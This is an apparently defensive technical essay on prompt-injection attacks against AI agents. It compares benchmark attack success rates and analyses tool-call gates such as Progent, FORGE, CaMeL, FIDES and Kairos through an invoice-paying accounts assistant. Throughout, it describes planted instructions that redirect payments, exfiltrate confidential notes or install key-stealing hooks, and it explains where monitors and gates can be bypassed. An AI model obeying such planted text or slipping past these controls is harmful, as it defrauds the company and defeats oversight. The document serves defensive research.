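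Shaw cites a similar result from a 2025 paper by Zhan, Fang and colleagues, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, in which adaptive attacks broke eight defences with success rates above 50%. Narisetty and colleagues report that a detector called Attention Tracker separated attacks from harmless text perfectly on standard benchmarks, but missed 69% of attacks on another fixed set and all of them under a simple adaptive attack.

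### Trying again

Even without adapting, an attacker can succeed more often by making more attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single attack from a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred.

If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)<sup>*k*</sup>, which is 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The reported rate is close to this for ten attempts but far lower for a hundred.

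The most likely reason is that some targets are much weaker than others. Suppose each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the test scenarios and no chance in the remaining 37%. The predicted success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts are then 4.7%, 34.1% and 63.0%, almost exactly what Gray Swan found. Other patterns might also fit, such as attacks so alike that they fail together. A single-attempt rate does not determine the rate after 100 attempts, so two models with the same 4.7% could end up at 10% and 99%.

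The results also don't show that 37% of the scenarios are safe. In its Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic explains that this benchmark, Agent Red Teaming (ART), uses attacks already collected from people attacking a range of models. All hundred attempts were drawn from this fixed pool, so the results show only that those scenarios resisted attacks from it. Narisetty and colleagues mistakenly attribute the three figures to adaptive attacks on coding agents. In Anthropic's adaptive coding tests, the attack success rates against Opus 4.5 were 0.3% to 0.7% on one attempt and 10.0% to 17.5% within 200.

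In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack other models in 21 scenarios over up to 15 rounds. The attacking model saw the defender's earlier responses, while the defender began each round with no memory. Attacks succeeded in 0–1% of cases in the first round alone and in 8.3% to 19.0% over 15 rounds.

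The two sets of figures are not enough to determine how much of that rise came from adapting rather than from repeated attempts. Fifteen independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once about 14% of the time, and per-attempt rates of 0.6% to 1.4% would reproduce the whole reported range. Isolating the effect of adapting would require a comparison with an attacker who gets 15 rounds but sees no responses.

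Their successful attacks had little in common with those in existing benchmarks, with similarity scores of 0.02 to 0.14 on a scale where 1 means the same. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one found alone. Average success rates also hid weaknesses in particular scenarios. Attacks succeeded at statistically equivalent overall rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4.

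### Newer models resist far better

Soft controls have improved a great deal since these defences and models appeared. On ART, Anthropic reports an attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 of roughly 0.1% after one attempt and 5–6% after a hundred. It calls these "adaptive attempts", but its Opus 4.5 card describes a pool of collected attacks. ART also has versions with and without direct attacks by the user, so the drop from 63% may not be a like-for-like comparison, though it is too large to dismiss.

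Anthropic has since retired ART because its models scored so well that the benchmark no longer distinguished between them. Its replacement, the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, came from a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of several AI developers and of British and American government institutes. It has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, again selected because they worked on several models.

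| Model | Success on one attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

These figures come from Anthropic's Opus 5 card. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) drew wider attention to them. The best model from another developer, Muse Spark, had an attack success rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts. The rate for GPT-5.6 Terra was 30.4%, though only one of Shaw's 43 attacks had succeeded against it. Anthropic cautions that its result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is not directly comparable with the others, because people had attacked that model in the competition that supplied the attacks, which made the test harder for it.

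An attack success rate of 0.2% is a real gain for a company that receives a few hundred invoices a year. It helps less when an attacker can reach many agents at once. If 10,000 separate assistants read an average benchmark attack, the attacker can expect about 20 successes.

Anthropic also tested Opus 5 with Gray Swan's Shade, an automated attacker that improves through search and training. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.56% of attempts and at least once in 13 scenarios, compared with 7.03% and 23 scenarios for Opus 4.8. If every attempt against Opus 5 had had the same 0.56% chance of success, Shade would have succeeded at least once in about 27 scenarios, so here too the failures cluster. With probes, which inspect tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them, Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.18% of attempts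 and at least once in 4 scenarios.

Shade was trained on these same scenarios, which favours the attacker, but against earlier models rather than Opus 5. The coding result therefore measures how well older attacks carry over to Opus 5. Anthropic had previously offered outsiders rewards for attacking its newest model directly, but was still setting up that programme for Opus 5 when it published the card.

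Computer-use tests, in which the model operates a screen as a person would, show how much a 0% attack success rate can depend on the attacker. Opus 4.5 with extended thinking withstood all of Shade's attacks in these tests, even over 200 attempts, and Anthropic said it would develop stronger attacks. For the next version, Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports attack success rates of 17.8% on one attempt and 78.6% within 200, or 57.1% with safeguards. In coding tasks, the rate for the same model was 0% over 200 attempts. These rates alone don't show whether the model had become more vulnerable when operating screens or the attacks had become stronger. For Opus 5, the computer-use rate fell to 0.54% of attempts, with successes in one of 14 scenarios.

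The denominator also matters. In an earlier browser test, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts per environment, and Anthropic reported that 1.4% of all the attacks Opus 4.5 encountered succeeded with improved safeguards. That rate does not measure how many of the environments an attacker could eventually break.

The strongest published result for soft controls comes from browser tasks with Opus 5. Professional attackers got ten attempts in each of 129 environments and succeeded in 11 environments. With Anthropic's "auto mode", which adds the probes and a classifier that can block tool calls, they succeeded in none. If the environments count as independent, zero in 129 is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3%. The card describes attackers who refined their attacks against the model, but mentions none who specifically tried to get past auto mode. Anthropic does not present any of these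 layers as a guarantee, and *How we contain Claude across products* states that "protection in the model layer will never be 100% effective".

### Tests that cannot tell

An attack success rate can also be low because the test never triggered the defence. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026), a single-author preprint, evaluated two gates on AgentDojo tasks, including Liu's own system. Liu also ran a follow-up, described as adaptive, with 24 new tasks and three models. If the first attack failed, another model read the transcript and wrote one revised version.

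The attack text reached the model in 211 of 212 first-round sessions, but no model attempted the attacker's goal in any of the 209 conclusive comparisons, including those with no control between the model and its tools. The gates therefore had no attacks to intercept, so their interception rate was zero out of zero. None of the 191 calls they refused in these runs served the attacker, so those refusals don't count as protection. The follow-up shows that this attacker, with a single revision, probably succeeds less than 1.8% of the time, but it provides no evidence about the gates.

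Errors in the harness can distort results in either direction. In the benchmark that Shaw audited, attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had a reported success rate of 62.8%. After Shaw corrected how the attacks were delivered and scored, the rate was zero. The model had opened the tampered content in 41 of 43 cases and ignored the instructions every time. The faulty fixed test had made the model look far weaker against those attacks than it was, although a stronger attacker might still succeed.

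Another small model could not produce a valid tool call in any of ten trivial tasks, so Shaw classes its security as unmeasurable rather than good. Hiding unneeded tools eliminated the one successful attack on GPT-5.6 Terra, but the sample was too small to show that this control helped. The plausible ranges for the attack success rate are 0.4% to 12.1% without the control and 0% to 8.2% with it.

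### What a test has to record

A violating action takes effect only if the attack text reaches the model, the model proposes the violating call and nothing blocks it. The attack success rate is therefore a product:

P(effect) = P(reach) × P(propose | reach) × P(not blocked | propose).

Any factor on the right of the equation can make the final rate zero. In Shaw's audit, P(reach) was close to zero. In Liu's follow-up, P(reach) was almost one but P(propose | reach) was zero, so the last factor was undefined. A tester who records only the final rate cannot tell whether the control worked or the attachment never reached the agent.

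| What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Whether the attack text reached the model | Undelivered attacks count as resisted |
| Each proposed call with its arguments | Honest payments count as successful attacks |
| Which component stopped a call, if any | The wrong control gets the credit |
| Results of the same attacks with the control off | A control gets credit for attacks that would have failed anyway |
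| Timeouts and crashes, listed separately | Broken runs count as successful defence |
| Success on the user's own task | An agent that refuses everything looks secure |
| Success by attempt and by scenario | A rate of 0.56% hides successes in 13 of 40 scenarios |
| The attacker's knowledge, feedback and budget | A single revision passes for an adaptive attack |

Like AgentDojo's designers, Nasr and colleagues distrust language models as judges of success. They also recommend that developers try to break their own defence by hand before publishing it. Even a thorough test gives only a lower bound on what the best attack could do. In their view, it can't prove that a defence is robust, and a developer can report at most that a serious attempt to break the defence failed.

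How thorough a test is depends partly on how many attempts the attacker gets. On ART, the success rate against Opus 4.5 nearly doubled between the tenth attempt and the hundredth, so a test that stopped after ten would have missed almost half of the successes.

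## How a gate decides whether a tool call may run

Testing a soft control requires guessing how persuasive the best possible invoice could be. A gate compares the model's proposed call with facts that the company controls, then runs or refuses the call. It doesn't check the invoice for signs of an attack.

### One payment through a gate

Suppose the model has read the paper merchant's invoice and proposes a call to `pay` with an account number, a sum of 1,240 euros and a reference. A gate would typically handle the call in six steps.

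1. Intercept the call. The harness passes every call to the gate, and only the gate holds the banking credential.
2. Parse the call into typed fields. The gate turns the model's text into an account number, an amount in euros and a reference. It refuses the call if a field is missing, unexpected or of the wrong type.
3. Look up trusted state. The gate fetches the supplier list and the payment limit from the company's own records, never from the invoice or from anything the model wrote.
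4. Decide. If *S* is the set of accounts on the supplier list, the gate allows the call when account ∈ *S* and 0 < amount ≤ 5,000. It refuses everything else.
5. Execute exactly what it checked. The gate builds the bank instruction from the fields it has just compared. If it forwarded the model's original text instead, the bank's software might read that text differently.
6. Filter the result. The bank's reply may include an account balance that the model doesn't need, which the gate removes. It may also include text that a stranger wrote, which the gate marks as untrusted before the model reads it.

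The outsider's request for 4,800 euros fails at the fourth step because the account isn't on the list. The listed supplier's request for 9,000 euros fails because of the amount. A listed supplier who asks for 4,800 euros that the company doesn't owe will get the money, since neither rule covers that case.

### The reference monitor

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described the same idea for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. A barrier around the machine could not stop a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could run their own programs, so Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor. It checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program may do for that user.

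A mechanism that does this must be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson used these requirements to show what was wrong with a Honeywell system of the time. Its hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, but suspended that check whenever the operating system did something on the program's behalf, such as reading a file. The check therefore didn't run on every access. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, it fails the size requirement, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse.

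The accounts assistant's gate could fail in the same ways. It is not tamper-proof if one of the assistant's tools can edit the supplier list, and calls can bypass it if the assistant also has a command line with access to the banking credential. The size requirement is another reason to keep language models out of the gate, because a person can read all of the few lines of code needed to check a payee and an amount, but nobody can read all of a model's weights.

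Anderson was also sceptical of testing by attack. In his view, if a team of hired attackers failed to break a system, its security was still unknown, and every such team until then had succeeded. More than fifty years later, Nasr and colleagues reached much the same view of tests on language models.

Agent gates still follow some principles that security engineers had set out by the mid-1970s. One is to refuse by default, allowing only listed actions. A mistake in such a list usually blocks something legitimate and somebody complains, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden actions lets something through, often unnoticed. Another, complete mediation, requires a check on every access and caution about reusing old verdicts. If a company drops a supplier at noon, a gate that reuses the morning's approval will keep letting the agent pay that supplier. A third, least privilege, is to give each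 program only the permissions its job requires. This is hard to apply to an agent because the job changes with every request.

### Rules on the tool and its arguments

A policy for the whole accounts department has to allow payments to every supplier, although the clerk has asked for a payment to only one. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, try to fit the policy to the task. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids one tool under certain conditions on its arguments. For the accounts assistant, in a notation close to theirs and with invented account numbers, it could look like this:

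```
allow read_invoice  when { file match "inbox/.*" }
allow find_supplier when { true }
allow pay           when { account in ["1041", "2277", "3090"],
                           amount > 0, amount <= 5000 }
```

When the model proposes a call, Progent selects the rules for that tool and checks the rules that forbid calls before those that allow them. The first rule whose conditions all hold decides the outcome. If no rule applies, Progent blocks the call, as it does here with a payment of 4,800 euros to account 6660. After blocking a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user, or return a message that explains the refusal so that the agent can continue with the rest of its task.

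Writing a new policy by hand for every request would be tedious, so a language model writes the initial policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside text. The model can then propose changes as the agent gathers more information. For example, once `find_supplier` has returned account 2277 for the paper merchant, the policy no longer needs to allow payments to the other two accounts.

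Letting a model rewrite the policy is risky, since by then it may have read a malicious invoice. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy with the current one. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. The new policy *P*′ is a narrowing if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

and otherwise an expansion. To find out which, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The solver looks for a call that *P*′ allows and *P* refuses. When the new policy restricts payments to account 2277, no such call exists, and Progent applies the change automatically. If the invoice has persuaded the model to add account 6660, a payment of 100 euros to that account is such a call, and the change needs approval. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only shrink, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. An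 attacker might still cause a narrowing that blocks an honest payment.

The Progent paper reports that, on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and roughly preserved task success. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Many of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

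Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in these tests to represent a careless user, so the 1.0% does not measure monotonic confinement. The solver could classify a change as dangerous but could not stop it, so the result depended on how well GPT-4o wrote policies after reading the attacker's text. With the initial policy frozen, the rate was 2.5%. Refusing all expansions gave a lower rate than approving them all, and a human reviewer reduced it to zero. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few to check.

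Progent can thus be a soft or a hard control, depending on one setting. It is soft if policy expansions are approved automatically. If it refuses all expansions, it enforces the initial policy as a hard control, provided that, as with Conseca, nobody has subverted the model that wrote the policy.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also warns that malicious tool results could lead to an update that relaxes the policy. It adds that the guarantee is only as good as the policy, and that Progent does not address attacks on the agent's text output. Shi and colleagues exclude such attacks from their aims, along with attacks that need only the permissions the task requires.

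### Rules that depend on earlier events

Suppose the accounts assistant has a fourth tool, `send_mail(to, body)`, so that it can tell suppliers when a payment is on its way. The company also has confidential notes on its suppliers, and it doesn't want text in an invoice to make the assistant email them out. A rule about the recipient doesn't help much, because suppliers are legitimate recipients. A rule about the body would have to detect confidential content in whatever form the model writes it.

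The two emails differ in what the assistant read before writing them. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) built a gate called FORGE that takes this history into account. It records each message, tool call and tool result as an event, and connects two events if the earlier one may have influenced the later one. A tool result may influence everything the agent does after reading it.

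The policy is written in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. A rule against the harmful email might look like this, where `:-` means "holds if" and a comma means "and":

```
Tainted(e) :- StrangersText(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).
Secret(e)  :- Confidential(e).
Secret(e)  :- DependsOn(e, f), Secret(f).
Deny(a)    :- MailsOutsider(a), Tainted(a), Secret(a).
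```

Suppose the assistant reads an invoice (event 1), then the confidential notes (event 2), and then tries to email a supplier (event 3). The gate holds the email and collects the facts. Event 1 is text from a stranger, event 2 is confidential, and event 3 would send mail to an outsider and depends on events 1 and 2. The first two rules mark event 1 as tainted and then event 3, because event 3 depends on event 1. The next two rules mark event 2 as secret and then event 3, because event 3 also depends on event 2. All three conditions of the last rule now hold for event 3, so the gate blocks the email.

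The second and fourth rules refer to themselves, so they follow influence through any number of steps, including messages between agents. A denial always overrides a permission. Policies can also require that something has happened, as in this rule against unapproved payments:

```
Deny(a) :- Payment(a), not Approved(a).
```

Datalog suits this job because evaluating its rules on a finite set of facts always ends and always gives the same answer. A more powerful programming language would allow policies whose evaluation never ends, which could leave a tool call such as a payment waiting indefinitely.

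Palumbo and colleagues report that FORGE resisted AgentDojo's attacks about as well as the data-tracking approach described below and let the agent complete substantially more tasks. These results would carry over to a company only if the software intercepts every relevant action and records each action's dependencies correctly. Policy authors can also connect a classifier to their rules, but a rule that depends on a classifier's output is no longer a hard control.

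The drawback of the history is that it shows only what may have influenced an action. Once the assistant has read an invoice and the confidential notes, the rule above blocks every email to an outsider, even a two-line message saying that the money has been sent.

### Planning before reading

A finer method, information-flow control, tracks individual values. It labels data with where it came from or who may read it, and checks the labels when a tool is about to use the data. Two agent designs, CaMeL and FIDES, combine this method with splitting the work between two models. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces the split to Willison's 2023 "Dual LLM" pattern, which keeps untrusted data out of the planning model's context.

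CaMeL, by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), turns the user's request into a program before the task begins. For the accounts assistant, the program could be:

```
invoice = read_invoice("latest.pdf")
account = find_supplier("paper merchant")
amount  = isolated_model("What is the total due?", invoice)
pay(account, amount, "paper merchant")
```

The planning model has read only the clerk's request when it writes these lines, so the invoice can't add a fifth line. The first line fetches the invoice, labeled with its origin. The second gets the account number from the company's own records. The third has a separate model read the invoice and return the total. This model has no tools, so an instruction in the invoice to pay someone else has no effect even if the model tries to obey it. The worst it can do is return the wrong amount, which still carries a label showing it came from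 the invoice.

At the fourth line, the gate checks the labels and values against the policy. A reasonable policy for `pay` would require an account number from the supplier list and accept an amount of up to 5,000 euros from an invoice. An attacker who wrote the invoice could then inflate the bill but not redirect the payment.

This works less well if the clerk writes "pay this bill" and the payee's account number appears only in the bill, as in the AgentDojo task that *NOMOS* discusses. The program then has to take the number from there. The number's label shows where it came from but not whether the clerk would accept that payee, so the gate has to refuse the call or refer it to someone.

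Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1. Attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time, but the agent completed only 38.0% of legitimate tasks, compared with 82.7% without a defence. They ran each configuration once and were comparing CaMeL with their own system. No user was present to approve blocked calls, which probably lowered the completion rate. But some of the loss comes from CaMeL's design. When the right next step depends on what a document contains, a program written beforehand may not include it. Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out of their tests on open-ended tasks for this reason.

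### Labels that combine

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) let the model plan as it goes. Their system, FIDES, gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The confidentiality label can be public or secret, or the set of people who may read the data.

When FIDES combines data, it combines the labels, always in the cautious direction. The result is trusted only if everything in it is trusted, and only people who may read every part may read the whole. Writing *i* for integrity and *R* for the set of readers,

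(*i*<sub>1</sub>, *R*<sub>1</sub>) ⊔ (*i*<sub>2</sub>, *R*<sub>2</sub>) = (*i*<sub>1</sub> ⊔ *i*<sub>2</sub>, *R*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>2</sub>),

where T ⊔ T = T and any combination that includes U is U. Suppose the notes on a supplier are trusted, and the accounts and audit departments may read them. The supplier's invoice is untrusted, and the accounts department and the supplier may read it. A text based on both is untrusted, and only the accounts department may read it.

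FIDES labels a model's output as if the model had used everything it read, because nobody can reliably trace which parts of the input produced which parts of the output. Before a tool runs, the gate applies one or both of these checks. A call with serious consequences may run only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. A call that sends data to someone may run only if every recipient is among the data's permitted readers.

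These checks severely limit an ordinary agent. Once the accounts assistant reads an invoice, everything it writes is untrusted, and it can't pay anyone for the rest of the session. To avoid this, FIDES hides any tool result that would make the model's context less trusted. It stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can still use the name in a later call, and FIDES then inserts the stored value along with its label. A call to `pay` can therefore combine a trusted account number with an untrusted amount, and the policy can set different requirements for each.

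Sometimes the planning model needs information about the hidden text to continue. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks the agent to look through three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. An isolated model reads the emails and may answer only true or false. FIDES reveals the answer to the planning model. If the answer is true, the isolated model extracts the date and participants into a hidden variable, and the planning model passes that variable to the calendar tool.

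The planning model has now read untrusted data, and an attacker may well have determined the answer, but a single yes or no is too short to contain an instruction. FIDES therefore includes the data's type in its labels, so that a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would refuse untrusted prose.

Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the number of successful attacks, counted after they reviewed AgentDojo's verdicts by hand, and the share of user tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it.

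| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding data stopped most attacks even without a gate, but some still succeeded because the model could look inside a variable. The label checks stopped these. With the checks on, hiding data raised average task success by about eight percentage points, but lowered it in the travel suite, where the policy already let many tools run on untrusted data.

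Both zeros need qualification. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company has no list of the fields that attacks will use, and if it wrongly trusts a field, an attack through that field will pass the gate. They also excluded cases in which the policy allowed the attacker's goal, such as sending a Slack message without a link, so a few attacks achieved their goal even though none broke the policy.

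The gate greatly reduces task success in banking. About 44% of the banking tasks require the agent to decide its next step from data it has read, often by opening a file and following the instructions in it. An agent that must not take instructions from untrusted files can't do that, so the gate was right to block many of these tasks. Other failures came from the model. GPT-4o, an older model, confused variable names and made unnecessary calls. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, task success in the travel suite rose from 41% to 68%.

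### Where the gate sits

A gate in the harness receives the tool name and typed arguments of each call, so rules about payees and amounts are easy to write. The company has to change the agent's code to install the gate, which it can't do with a closed product.

A proxy, a separate program between the agent and its tools, avoids this problem. Progent can run as a library inside the agent, which takes a few lines of new code and lets it check every tool. It can also run as a proxy, which needs no changes to the agent except new addresses for the model and the tool servers. But some agents have built-in tools that don't use those servers, so the proxy never receives their calls.

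A gate in either position can miss actions when a tool can run code. Suppose the accounts assistant gets a tool called `run_script` to reconcile spreadsheets. The gate receives one declared action, a request to run a certain script. If the script connects to the bank directly, the gate never receives a call to `pay`. Hempel and colleagues argue that a gate at this point receives only the actions that an agent declares. Whether it checks everything then depends on how the company has set up the rest of the system, such as whether the script can reach the banking credential.

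Kairos runs the entire agent inside a small virtual machine and puts the gate at that machine's boundary. The machine has three exits, for files in the working directory, network traffic and the user's terminal. A payment leaves as the same kind of network request whether it comes from a script or a tool call. Each check takes about two milliseconds or less, which is negligible compared with the time a model needs to answer.

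A gate at the boundary covers more actions but has less information about what the data in them means. An account number is just a string inside a web request, with no label to show where it came from. To infer its origin, Kairos keeps a record of values that the agent has received from trusted sources, and it trusts the account number if it matches one of them, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. It also searches outgoing data for pieces of sensitive text that the agent has read.

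These comparisons can miss a trusted value that the agent has reformatted, in which case the gate treats an honest request as suspicious. They can also miss a secret that the agent has disguised, and the gate may then let it out. Hempel and colleagues therefore assume that a hijacked agent doesn't deliberately disguise data. If it does, every effect still has to pass through the gate, but the gate may make the wrong decision.

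### Holding an action until more is known

Some harmful actions look the same as legitimate ones. In an example from Hempel and colleagues, a coding agent sets up a project by following a guide it found online. The guide tells it to install a hook, a small script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code, and this hook steals a private key. Many projects use legitimate hooks, so a gate that refuses all hooks will also block legitimate work.

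Besides allowing or refusing a tool call, Kairos can wait. It writes the hook to a temporary copy of the files and lets the agent continue. When the agent saves its work, the hook runs inside the virtual machine and tries to send the key to an outside address. The policy refuses that request. The attempt is also good evidence against the hook itself, so Kairos discards the hook, which was never in the real project.

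A network request can also be held if the agent only needs confirmation that it succeeded. Kairos could hold a payment, give the agent a placeholder reply, and send the payment later or never. Kairos has to decide immediately on requests that fetch information, because the agent needs the answer. If Kairos eventually refuses a held action, it tells the agent, which would otherwise continue as if the action had gone through.

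By default, a language model decides whether to release the held actions, though a person can do it instead. The model reads the user's task, the held actions, where their values came from and what happened afterwards. Like AgentBouncer's arbiter, it can be persuaded by planted text, but it can't release anything that the policy refuses outright. Kairos is therefore a hard control on actions the policy forbids and a soft control on those it leaves open.

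On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of honest tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without a defence. In the same tests, 11.5% of attacks succeeded against Progent. When Hempel and colleagues refused all held actions instead of having the model review them, the attack success rate stayed about the same, but the agent completed only 42.7% of honest tasks. Most of the attacks that still succeeded therefore probably used actions that the policy released without model review.

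These figures are little evidence about the boundary itself, because the benchmark left the hard part of Kairos largely untested. AgentDojo's tools are simulated, so an adapter reported each tool call to Kairos with its name and arguments. The benchmark therefore didn't include the undeclared actions that motivated the design. The test policies also contained no outright prohibitions, because Hempel and colleagues didn't want to benefit from knowing the attacks in advance.

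Two other benchmarks exposed weaknesses. In AgentDyn, where the agent discovers what to do as it works, attacks succeeded only 1.7% of the time, but the agent completed just 37.1% of its tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% for the undefended agent. Completion fell most on tasks that continued past two or more held actions, because later steps often needed the real results of those actions. In AutoDojo, an attacking model rewrites each injection over six rounds, with no feedback except whether the last version worked. It succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The successful attacks targeted tasks where the user had told the agent to do what a document said, which the deciding model treated as permission.

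### The designs compared

All five designs need software that intercepts the right actions and a policy that matches what the company wants. The table lists what else each one requires. The task figures for CaMeL and Kairos come from Hempel and colleagues, and those for FIDES come from Costa and colleagues.

| Design | What it checks | What it must also trust | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Tool name and arguments, against rules for the current task | The model that writes the first policy, and whoever approves expansions | Extra model calls; approval for about 6% of policy changes |
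| FORGE | The action and every earlier event that may have influenced it | The record of events and their dependencies | Honest actions blocked because of text that played no part in them |
| CaMeL | The origin of each value, in a program written before the agent reads anything | The user's request and the labels on data | 38.0% of honest tasks completed, against 82.7% undefended; unsuited to open-ended tasks |
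| FIDES | Integrity and permitted readers of the call and its arguments | The labels on every data source | 52.5% of banking tasks completed, against 98.8% undefended |
| Kairos | Files and network requests that leave a virtual machine | The virtual machine and its host; for held actions, the deciding model | Up to about 2 ms per operation; fewer open-ended tasks completed under attack |

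## The argument that a gate gives a guarantee

Supporters of hard mediation claim that a gate gives a structural guarantee, which is stronger than good test results. They say that certain actions can't take effect, whatever the model writes, as long as certain facts about the system are true. The claim has to follow logically from those facts, so it matters exactly which facts the argument needs.

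### Five premises

Let *c* be a proposed call, with its tool name and arguments. Let *s* be the trusted state at that moment, such as the supplier list and the payment limit. A gate is a function

*g*(*c*, *s*) ∈ {allow, deny},

and an executor, the code that carries out calls, runs *c* only if *g*(*c*, *s*) = allow. The argument has five premises:

1. Every route to an effect passes through the gate.
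2. Neither the attacker nor the model can alter the gate, its policy or its trusted state.
3. The gate's verdict uses no model's judgement.
4. The call that the gate checks is the call that the executor runs.
5. The policy denies every violating action.

Suppose that an action takes effect. By premise 1, it came from a call that went through the gate and got the verdict "allow". By premise 4, the action is the one that this call described. By premise 2, the gate applied the company's own rules to the company's own records, and by premise 3 the verdict depended on nothing else. The action therefore belongs to the set

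*A*(*s*) = {*c* : *g*(*c*, *s*) = allow}.

This reasoning depends on the model's output only as the source of *c*. The conclusion that only allowed calls run therefore holds for every possible output.

Even without premise 3, only approved calls would run. But an attacker who controlled a judging model could get any call approved, so *A*(*s*) could contain every call and the conclusion would rule nothing out.

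Premises 1 to 4 don't mention what the company wants. Let *V*(*s*) be the set of calls that would violate its intent in state *s*. Premise 5 states that

*A*(*s*) ∩ *V*(*s*) = ∅,

so no allowed call is a violating one. Only with this premise does it follow that no violating action takes effect. The attack success rate is then zero even if the model proposes the attacker's payment every time, and it is zero for the best possible invoice as well as for the average one.

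The state can change during a task, so the argument applies to each call in turn, using the state at the time of that call. Premise 2 has to hold throughout the task.

### The premises in the accounts department

The gate from the previous section allows a payment if the account is on the supplier list and the amount is above zero and at most 5,000 euros.

| Premise | What it requires of the accounts assistant |
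|---|---|
| 1. Every route passes the gate | No tool can reach the bank except through the gate |
| 2. Nobody can alter the gate | No tool can edit the supplier list, the limit or the gate's code |
| 3. No model judgement | The gate compares an account number and an amount with stored values |
| 4. Same call checked and run | The executor builds the bank instruction from the fields that the gate compared |
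| 5. The policy denies every violating action | Every payment that the company forbids breaks the payee rule or the amount rule |

If the first four rows are true, no invoice can make the assistant pay an unlisted account or send more than 5,000 euros in one payment, even if the invoice contains an attack the company didn't foresee.

The fifth row is true if the company forbids only those two things, but false if it also forbids paying bills it doesn't owe, because the gate allows payment of a listed supplier's bogus bill for 4,800 euros. The company could add its purchase orders to the trusted state and require every payment to match one. Premise 5 would then depend on the orders being correct.

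### The Command Gate theorem

Bhattarai and Vu (2026) state a version of this argument as a theorem in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, a preprint from Los Alamos National Laboratory. In their design, the model requests a privileged tool call by choosing an action type from a finite set 𝒜 and filling in typed parameters. It can't write free-form calls to these tools. A function σ then maps the action, its parameters and the context (the user, the session and the data labels) to allow or deny. If σ allows the action, trusted code called an adapter turns it into a tool call.

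According to the theorem, if σ is correctly implemented, no sequence of model outputs can execute an action that is outside 𝒜 or that σ denies. "Correctly implemented" here means that σ is deterministic, provides complete mediation (premise 1) and is non-LLM (premise 3). Determinism means that the same call in the same context always gets the same verdict, which was implicit above in treating *g* as a function.

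Those conditions omit premises 2 and 4. If an adapter sent an allowed email to the wrong person, a forbidden action would run even though all three conditions could still hold. Bhattarai and Vu address this elsewhere by listing the adapters and the policy engine among the components that developers must protect. They don't prove the theorem, but the short derivation above proves it once the two missing premises are added.

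The argument does not need premise 5, because Bhattarai and Vu define a violation as an action that the deployment's policy would deny, so an allowed action can never be one. They acknowledge that a user who may send emails can still send harmful ones. Their own example shows how much the guarantee depends on the policy. A research assistant may email confidential text only after an action named DECLASSIFY has released it. The model can propose DECLASSIFY itself, and none of the three example rules explicitly sets conditions for it. If σ always allowed DECLASSIFY, a hijacked model could release the text and then email it without contradicting the theorem.

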